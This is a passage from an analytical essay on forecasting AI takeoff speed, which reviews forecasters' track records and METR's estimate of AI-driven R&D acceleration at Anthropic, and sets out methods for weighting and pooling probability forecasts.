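| Ryan Greenblatt | AI makes AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | 2026 | About 1.7 times, going by METR's estimate | Too slow, if METR is right |

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He did not limit the prediction to his own company. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 reported that Claude's share of the company's code contributions was above 90% in September, a year after the deadline. The share may have passed 90% some months earlier, but Anthropic makes Claude and was bound to be among the first companies to reach that level. Amodei was right about the trend but expected it to move much faster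 than it did.

Musk's prediction, from a post on X in March 2024, has been less accurate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, disagreed with Musk by name and correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, though most forecasters would have predicted the same.

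*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with enough numerical predictions to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own forecasts, which warrants some suspicion, but theyிchose the lower figure when another way of averaging would have given 75% from the start. The scenario also showed the year they considered most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later.

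Forecasters with good records can still be wrong. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything below about 15 hours. By early March METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from five. Ten months before her forecast was due, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was much too conservative. The margin of error on METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so she was partly reacting to a very noisy number.

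### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the best-known study of whether famous experts forecast well. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. Simple extrapolation of recent trends was more accurate than most of the experts. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock argued that people who see everything through one big idea tell clear, confident stories, which suit the media but lead to bad forecasts.

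The explanation should carry over to AI, because journalists still like a clear story, and so do podcast listeners. Musk's forecast fits it well. But the effect may be weaker in AI, for two reasons. Tetlock's pundits were watching events from outside, while Amodei runs one of the companies he makes predictions about. And betting on little change was usually wise in Tetlock's data, but in AI it has recently led to poor forecasts, so someone with one big idea about rapid progress would have predicted benchmark results better than many careful people.

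Nobody has repeated Tetlock's study with AI experts. Doing so would take hundreds of scored predictions from famous and obscure people on the same questions. A few well-known people placed near the top of the AI Digest survey, but they are known for forecasting. Tetlock's finding is a reason to give no extra credit for fame, but it doesn't justify assuming that a famous forecaster is wrong.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

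All these scores concern what AI can do, but takeoff depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Only companies had data on that until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

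The estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

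METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence for this. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

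Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Critics read the public part differently. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models had a very similar doubling of pace in 2024. That doubling came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited it to AI agents, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, so their speed-up in late 2025 could be the same jump a year later.

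If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration was a one-off gain from a new training method and won't reinforce itself. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR's lower figure for all developers also fits, since much of the industry had made its jump before October 2025. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single leap with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the points quite well. The faster growth after the leap would still be a substantial acceleration that needs explaining.

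The rival explanations make different predictions. If coding agents are the cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because it has such agents too. METR may also have seen redacted evidence that rules out the late-jump theory, but outsiders can't know whether it did.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's estimate would mean for individual researchers. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute and better software had each supplied half of the growth in AI capability, and compute kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast.

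Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times the labour, as if each researcher did ten days of work a day.

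In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, some staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered with little thought. Technical workers in METR's spring 2026 survey had reported a far smaller effect, saying that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Under Cotra's formula, a twofold labour gain speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.2.

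That is about what Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So whether METR's report is surprising depends on whether Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than other technical workers do. They might, because they have better models and more computing power, but self-reports aren't a reliable way to find out.

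An experiment would be better, and METR has run a small one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between models released a few months apart. But a computer could check the task's result, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. The task also didn't involve choosing which experiment to run.

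### Company figures on automated research

The numbers companies publish about themselves can mislead in either direction. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code merged per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

OpenAI instead counts the tasks its agents finish. In November it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of their October research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own assessment, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern".

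In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends predict for the same models. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Estimates from the *AI 2027* scenario were over 100 times too long.

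Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because staff choose what to hand over. As AI improves, they will probably give it harder tasks, so its success rate would rise more slowly than its ability. The comparison also doesn't settle how much AI speeds up research. A researcher can work much faster if AI does half of their short tasks, even if it never finishes a long one.

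Companies don't always exaggerate. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the company's data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

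Anthropic had a reason to be cautious about reporting a large speedup, because a doubling of progress due to AI is close to the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The same company can therefore have a motive to describe progress as fast to investors and as slow in a safety report.

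METR (2026) had made a related complaint in May about Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. Over twenty months, the forecast dates moved later by years and then earlier again.

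| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians | Trends, war games, expert feedback |
| December 2025 | Median for automated coding moves three to five years later | A new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | New methods using coding speed-ups and revenue |
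| November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster whose dates always move the same way could have predicted the next revision and made it already. But a date that can shift by years within months is also uncertain by years, which readers miss if they quote only the latest date.

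Some of the changes came from judgement as well as data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 after new measurements. He also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings his forecast date for automated coding forward by about six months.

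By August the team was looking for something to replace time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any would.

METR's report then implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that can replace human AI researchers. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

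These methods give similar results, but most of them share the same inputs. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. At that level, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the AI Futures Project would have had little reason to change its dates so sharply. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

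### Why missed benchmarks are weak evidence about takeoff

Panels have underestimated AI's test scores, but this is weak evidence that they also underestimate takeoff speed, because benchmark forecasts are mainly about timelines. If AI matches expert programmers in 2027, a forecaster who expected that in 2032 could still be right that superintelligence takes another ten years.

People also disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. They disagree more about how much a high score matters than about how fast scores will rise, so Erdil could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still keep his long timeline.

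Recent results give his side some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that takes judgement, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If judgement is the bottleneck in AI research, scores on checkable tasks could keep exceeding expectations without a fast takeoff following.

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of measurable progress, which ran at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. But its authors read METR's report as showing that AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, the scenario's overestimate of measurable progress did not extend to its prediction about AI speeding up research.

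The misses are still some evidence, and one old disagreement shows roughly how much. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano argued about takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expected it to be far more sudden. They chose a nearer event to disagree about, which was whether AI would win gold at the maths Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did win gold by then. Someone who had been evenly split between their views of takeoff, and who took 8% and 16% as the probabilities those views implied, should have moved from 50% to about 67% for Yudkowsky's. That still leaves about a one in three chance that Christiano's view was better.

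METR's estimate is closer to the subject because it measures the feedback loop directly. But it covers one company over about a year, while people still direct most of the research. Takeoff speed depends on whether each gain makes the next one come faster, and a single measurement can't show that. If METR repeated the measurement in 2027 and found progress at three or four times the old rate, with computing power growing no faster than before, that would be the first direct evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. If the rate were still about two, nostalgebraist's one-off jump would look much more likely.

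## How to weight the sources

No source has a good enough track record to rely on alone, so anyone who wants a probability of a fast takeoff has to combine several. They need to choose one question, judge how well each source answers it, correct for sources that repeat one another, and take a weighted average. In the worked example below, a survey median of 20%, a platform figure of 44% and an insider's claim of 80% combine to about 37%. Other weights give answers from 29% to 62%, depending mostly on how much weight the insider gets.

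### Fixing the question

The example uses this question: once AI systems do nearly all AI research, what is the chance that, within two years, AI progress becomes at least ten times as fast as its average pace from 2018 to 2024? The baseline matters because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving at about twice their earlier pace, so for those models, ten times today's pace would be about twenty times the earlier one.

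No survey or platform has asked exactly this question. The median researcher's 20% in the 2023 survey was for technology of every kind, over the two years after HLMI. That may be too low here, because AI could improve ten times as fast while drug trials and construction continue at much the same pace. It may also be too high, because machines that can do every human task might speed up research more than machines that can only do AI research. The example leaves the figure at 20%.

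The platform figure has to be estimated from a Metaculus question, posted by casens, about the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence. In October 2025 the median was about 33 months, with a 25% chance of nine months or less. If probability rises evenly with the logarithm of time between those two points, the chance of a gap of two years or less is about 44%. The same method gives 39% for an earlier forecast on casens's question, from 283 people instead of 332, and 51% for the related question about a superintelligent oracle. Superintelligence could also arrive within two years without a tenfold speed-up, if little work remained when weak AGI arrived. The 44% is therefore only a rough substitute for an answer to the example's question.

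Company heads rarely attach probabilities to their claims about takeoff, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a researcher at a leading AI company says publicly that the chance is 80%.

### Judging each source

| | Survey median | Metaculus forecast | Insider's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All technology, starting from HLMI | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Answers the question directly |
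| Date | October 2023 | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
| Selection | 15% of the authors contacted replied | Users pick their own questions | Bold claims get more attention |
| Track record | Mixed on AI milestones | None on takeoff | Unknown, though some company heads have been too early |
| Private information | Little | Little | Internal data on today's speed-up |
| Overlap | Respondents share training and reading | Users have probably seen the surveys | Colleagues rely on the same data |

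A reader then has to turn these judgements into weights. Weather forecasters can calculate weights from past forecasts and outcomes, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains, but there are no past takeoffs to learn from. A reader can instead guess each source's typical error and make its weight proportional to one divided by the square of that error. This rule is best when the sources are unbiased and their errors are unrelated.

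If the Metaculus figure's typical error is 1.2 times the survey median's, and the insider's is 1.8 times the survey median's, the weights are about 50% for the survey, 35% for Metaculus and 15% for the insider. These error sizes are guesses, but they are easier to argue about than bare percentages.

### Two ways to average probabilities

An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The linear pool is a weighted average, in which p₁ is the first source's probability, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1:

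p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool first turns each probability into odds, p/(1−p), and takes the natural logarithm. It averages the results and then turns the average back into a probability:

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ)), and p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

The two pools give similar answers unless a source is very confident. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%, the linear pool gives about 25% and the log-odds pool gives about 3% (*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, 2022). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as an advantage of the log-odds pool, because an expert who gives a very low probability may have a good reason. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the log-odds pool as averaging the experts' evidence instead of their conclusions.

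*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities. This is correct if one expert is right and the others add nothing, but nobody knows which one is right. The linear pool also limits the damage one unreliable source can do, because probabilities can't go above 100%, while log-odds have no limit.

The post also points out that log-odds averages may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters consider a short, a medium and a long takeoff, and each gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds pool gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the probability of a short takeoff then depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

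Some commenters on the post still prefer log-odds because it has scored better on resolved Metaculus questions. One of them simulated experts who watched the same events but stopped at different times. Log-odds did better there too, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts with later information. The simulation is a reasonable model of an insider who sees results months early, but it fits less well if the insider is extreme for another reason, such as enthusiasm.

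Linear pools also tend to be too cautious. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the ordinary linear pool can't correct for this, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the pooled forecast can become underconfident as the individual forecasts move apart. But this caution matters less for takeoff, where overconfidence seems the bigger danger.

For public claims about takeoff, the linear pool is the safer default. The log-odds pool suits a group of careful forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence. The choice of pool may matter less than the weights. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, log-odds averages scored slightly better than linear ones, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores about twice as much.

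When the sources forecast a length of time, pooling the probabilities for each period is better than averaging the medians. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of superintelligence was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. The Metaculus forecast implies roughly 44% and 84%, though from a different starting point. With equal weights, the pooled chance is 27% within two years and 72% within thirty, which leaves 28% for a takeoff longer than thirty years. Averaging the two medians, about 24 years and just under three years, would give 13 years and hide how wide the range is.

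### Counting opinions that overlap

Neither the statements of prominent voices nor the researcher surveys correct for double counting. If ten people read the same report and repeat its conclusion, treating them as ten sources counts that report ten times.

A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose n people's estimates have errors of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between their errors. The variance of the group's average is then (1+(n−1)r)/n times one person's variance. For m people with unrelated errors, it would be 1/m times one person's. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

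effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

If r is the correlation between people's errors, 20 public figures at r = 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent opinions, and 300 survey respondents at r = 0.2 count as about 4.9. These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody can measure errors about takeoff until one happens. Adding more people can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 for the public figures and 5 for the respondents. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that when r is 1, any number of experts is worth no more than one.

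People sometimes use the correlation between opinions for r because they can observe it, but two people may agree because both are right rather than because they share an error.

Researchers have measured r for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers, where the correct judgement is known.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
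| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine language models on the judging panel were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. These correlations don't carry over directly to human experts, but they show how quickly a moderate correlation reduces the number of effectively independent opinions on a panel.

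Unanimity is also much less reassuring when sources tend to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. This rose to about once in 2,000 cases when the simulation's underlying variables had a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 67 when the correlation was 0.5.

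The effective number of 4.9 respondents applies only when the survey is used to judge whether researchers are right. When it is used to find out what researchers believe, 300 randomly chosen respondents count as 300. Researchers have had similar training and read the same papers, so they tend to make the same errors, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. A larger sample from the same population would repeat these errors. Doubling the survey to 600 would raise the effective number only from 4.93 to 4.97, while adding 300 people from another field, with unrelated errors, would double it. Similarly, in SynthAVE's panel, errors were more correlated among judges built on related models (0.53) than among judges from different model families (0.34).

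Correcting for overlap can increase the weight of the public figures relative to the survey. The twenty public figures would get 6% of the combined weight by headcount, with the rest going to the 300 survey respondents. Their share would rise to 28% by effective number, assuming that typical members of the two groups are equally accurate and that the groups' errors are unrelated.

Readers can often spot double counting by tracing claims to their origin. METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within eight days, Cotra, Mowshowitz, Patel and Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) had all written about it. Their analysis may deserve some weight of its own, but the measurement should count only once. The same goes for the September white paper, which Stan and Olson both covered on the day it came out.

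### A worked example

With weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, the linear pool gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.35 × 44% + 0.15 × 80%, or about 37%. For the log-odds pool, the three probabilities convert to log-odds of −1.39, −0.24 and 1.39. Their weighted average is −0.57, which converts back to a probability of about 36%.

The next table varies the weights and keeps the three probabilities the same.

| Survey | Metaculus | Insider | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
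|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| 59% | 41% | 0% | 30% | 29% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 31% | 29% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 43% | 42% |
| One third | One third | One third | 48% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 61% | 62% |

The insider's weight matters most because the insider's estimate is furthest from the other two. In the linear pool, moving ten points of weight from the survey to the insider raises the combined estimate by six points, while moving them to Metaculus raises it by 2.4. The choice of pooling method changes the combined estimate by at most two points.

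The linear answer also depends on how the reader converts the survey result, which covers all technology, into a figure for AI alone. If the reader converts the researchers' 20% to 35%, the linear answer rises from 37% to 45%.

The choice of pool matters far more if the insider is extremely confident. If the insider says 99.9% instead of 80%, then with the original weights the linear answer rises only from 37% to 40%, but the log-odds answer rises from 36% to 56%. One person can move the log-odds result that much just by expressing more confidence, which is a good reason not to use that pool for public claims.

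Both pools also always give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be wrong when the sources have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each move to 25%. Their combined evidence implies 10%, but either pool gives 25%. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the right combined answer would be 50%. To go outside the range, the reader must know where the experts started and that their evidence didn't overlap, and for takeoff both are usually unclear.

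### Treating a bold statement as evidence

Most prominent people give no probability, so their statements can't be pooled as forecasts. The reader can instead estimate how likely a person would be to make a given statement if takeoff will be fast, and how likely if it will be slow. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of a fast takeoff by this ratio gives the updated odds.

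Suppose a reader starts from 30%, the linear answer without the insider. Here "fast" means that the answer to the example's question is yes. The speakers and their probabilities are invented.

| What happens | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company head raising money predicts a fast takeoff | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| The company head makes no such prediction | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
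| A long-standing sceptic predicts a fast takeoff | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |
| The sceptic makes no such prediction | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 24% |

The head of an AI company has a commercial reason to predict a fast takeoff and would probably do so whether or not one was coming. Such a prediction is therefore weak evidence, and silence would be more informative. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his doubts about whether AI can improve itself without people are stronger evidence than the same doubts from someone with no commercial interest.

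Patel resembles the sceptic in the table, but he changed his mind in 2026 partly because of METR's estimate. A reader who has already counted that estimate should use a likelihood ratio well below six for Patel.

Statements from twenty company heads, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 30% to over 99.9% if they were independent. If they overlap so much that they count as 1.9 independent statements, the combined ratio is about 2.2 and the probability rises to 48%.

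A news report that "an expert" predicts a fast takeoff is almost worthless as evidence. If each of a hundred commentators independently has a 5% chance of predicting a fast takeoff even when it will be slow, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. It helps to choose the people first and then look up what all of them said.

A formal setting can make a statement more credible, but the content still has to be relevant. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI. Misleading investors can have legal consequences, so the company probably chose those words carefully. But companies also disclose possible risks to protect themselves, and Anthropic could have written the same sentence even if progress were going to level off at three times the old pace.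 The statement is good evidence about research in late 2026, but only weakly indicates whether a tenfold speed-up will follow.

### Should arguments and measurements replace polling?

Some people would rather examine the evidence than ask for opinions. Grace partly agrees, writing that where trustworthy quantitative models exist, they are "of course" better than researchers' guesses.

No existing measurements settle how fast AI takeoff would be. The best-known model gives either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well. Even METR says that much of the redacted evidence behind its Anthropic estimate had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the takeoff question is about a later period, when AI does nearly all the research. CSET's workshop concluded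 that new data may not settle the dispute either. Someone still has to judge what the measurements imply, and a poll is one way to collect those judgements.

The objection does justify giving less weight to opinions formed before the measurements. The survey is from 2023, so it can't reflect METR's 2026 findings. A reader could add a forecast based on METR's data as a fourth source, and make room for it mostly by reducing the survey's weight.

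Readers who can follow the arguments should also use their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's opinion should replace a layperson's own reasons or be added to them. Adding it risks counting the same reasons twice if the layperson learned them from the expert.

### Do insiders deserve far more weight?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been right most often recently, but it lists selection bias, incentives to hype and a lack of forecasting expertise as weaknesses. Even Williams, a sceptic, says people should not completely dismiss tech leaders, because they have built a hugely successful industry on technology that works.

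The 15% weight in the example already assumes that the insider is more accurate than an ordinary researcher. If 300 respondents count as 4.9 independent opinions, the typical error of their average is 45% of a single respondent's. An insider whose error is 1.8 times the survey's therefore has about 81% of a single respondent's error. To deserve the same weight as the whole survey, the insider's typical error would have to be less than half a respondent's, and to deserve three times the survey's weight, as in the table's last row, about a quarter.

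*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) compares, in general terms, the average of a crowd's judgments with the judgment of an individual chosen for skill. Which is more accurate depends on the individual's skill, the crowd's bias, and how much its members' judgments overlap. An insider who was sufficiently more accurate than other researchers could reasonably outweigh the survey, but nobody has shown that any insider is that accurate about takeoff.

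Insiders' private information also covers only today's speed-up, not what follows full automation. Once an outside group such as METR has published some of that information, a reader who has already counted it shouldn't give insiders extra weight for knowing it.

A reader can also trust someone without adopting their probability. *Deference Done Better* (2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. You might still do better by letting her decide, whatever the payoffs, even though you wouldn't adopt 75% as your own probability. Similarly, a government could let a well-informed insider's warning guide its preparations and still forecast a probability below 80%.

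The people who first developed the arguments about takeoff may likewise deserve credit for noticing something important, but that doesn't make them the best judges of how likely it is.

### Does it matter that researchers aren't trained forecasters?

Knowing how to build AI is a different skill from assigning accurate probabilities. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives rough estimates of forecasting skill on a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. It puts the wisdom of crowds at 25, professional superforecasters at 35, and the best team under ideal conditions at 40 to 50.

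Those scores come mostly from geopolitical questions. The essay suggests that long-range questions about AI could reward a very deep understanding of the subject, because less of the outcome depends on luck. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people selected for forecasting current events may be no better than others at forecasting radically new ones. Superforecasters underestimated AI's test results more than subject experts did.

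Researchers' forecasting record is better than the objection suggests. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the 2016 survey and found six forecasts too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Later rounds were probably less accurate.

If a reader accepts the objection and moves half of the survey's weight to Metaculus, where forecasters are at least scored on other questions, the linear answer rises from 37% to 43%.

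### Can anyone be an expert on an unprecedented event?

80,000 Hours concedes that nobody can reliably say when AGI will arrive and that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises policy leaders for often deferring to AI experts on long-term change. In its example, UN secretary-general António Guterres presented a 2023 statement about extinction risk as the experts' uniform view, even though the field was deeply divided.

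There may be no experts on takeoff as a whole, but economists, AI researchers and superforecasters each have expertise relevant to part of it. Because these groups have different weaknesses, their errors should overlap less than errors within one group, so pooling forecasts across groups is more useful than pooling them within one.

The lack of precedent is also a reason for a low starting probability. Williams argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that imminent superintelligence would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history. If someone starts at 1%, even the sceptic's change of mind, with its likelihood ratio of six, raises their probability to only about 6%.

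However, Williams is talking about the whole sequence of events happening within a few years. The example's question assumes that AI already does nearly all AI research, which is a large part of what makes the whole sequence extraordinary. A reader might think there is a 5% chance of AI reaching that point soon, and a 20% chance that a tenfold speed-up would then follow within two years. That reader gives the whole sequence a 1% chance, which is very unlikely, but still agrees with the median researcher about takeoff.
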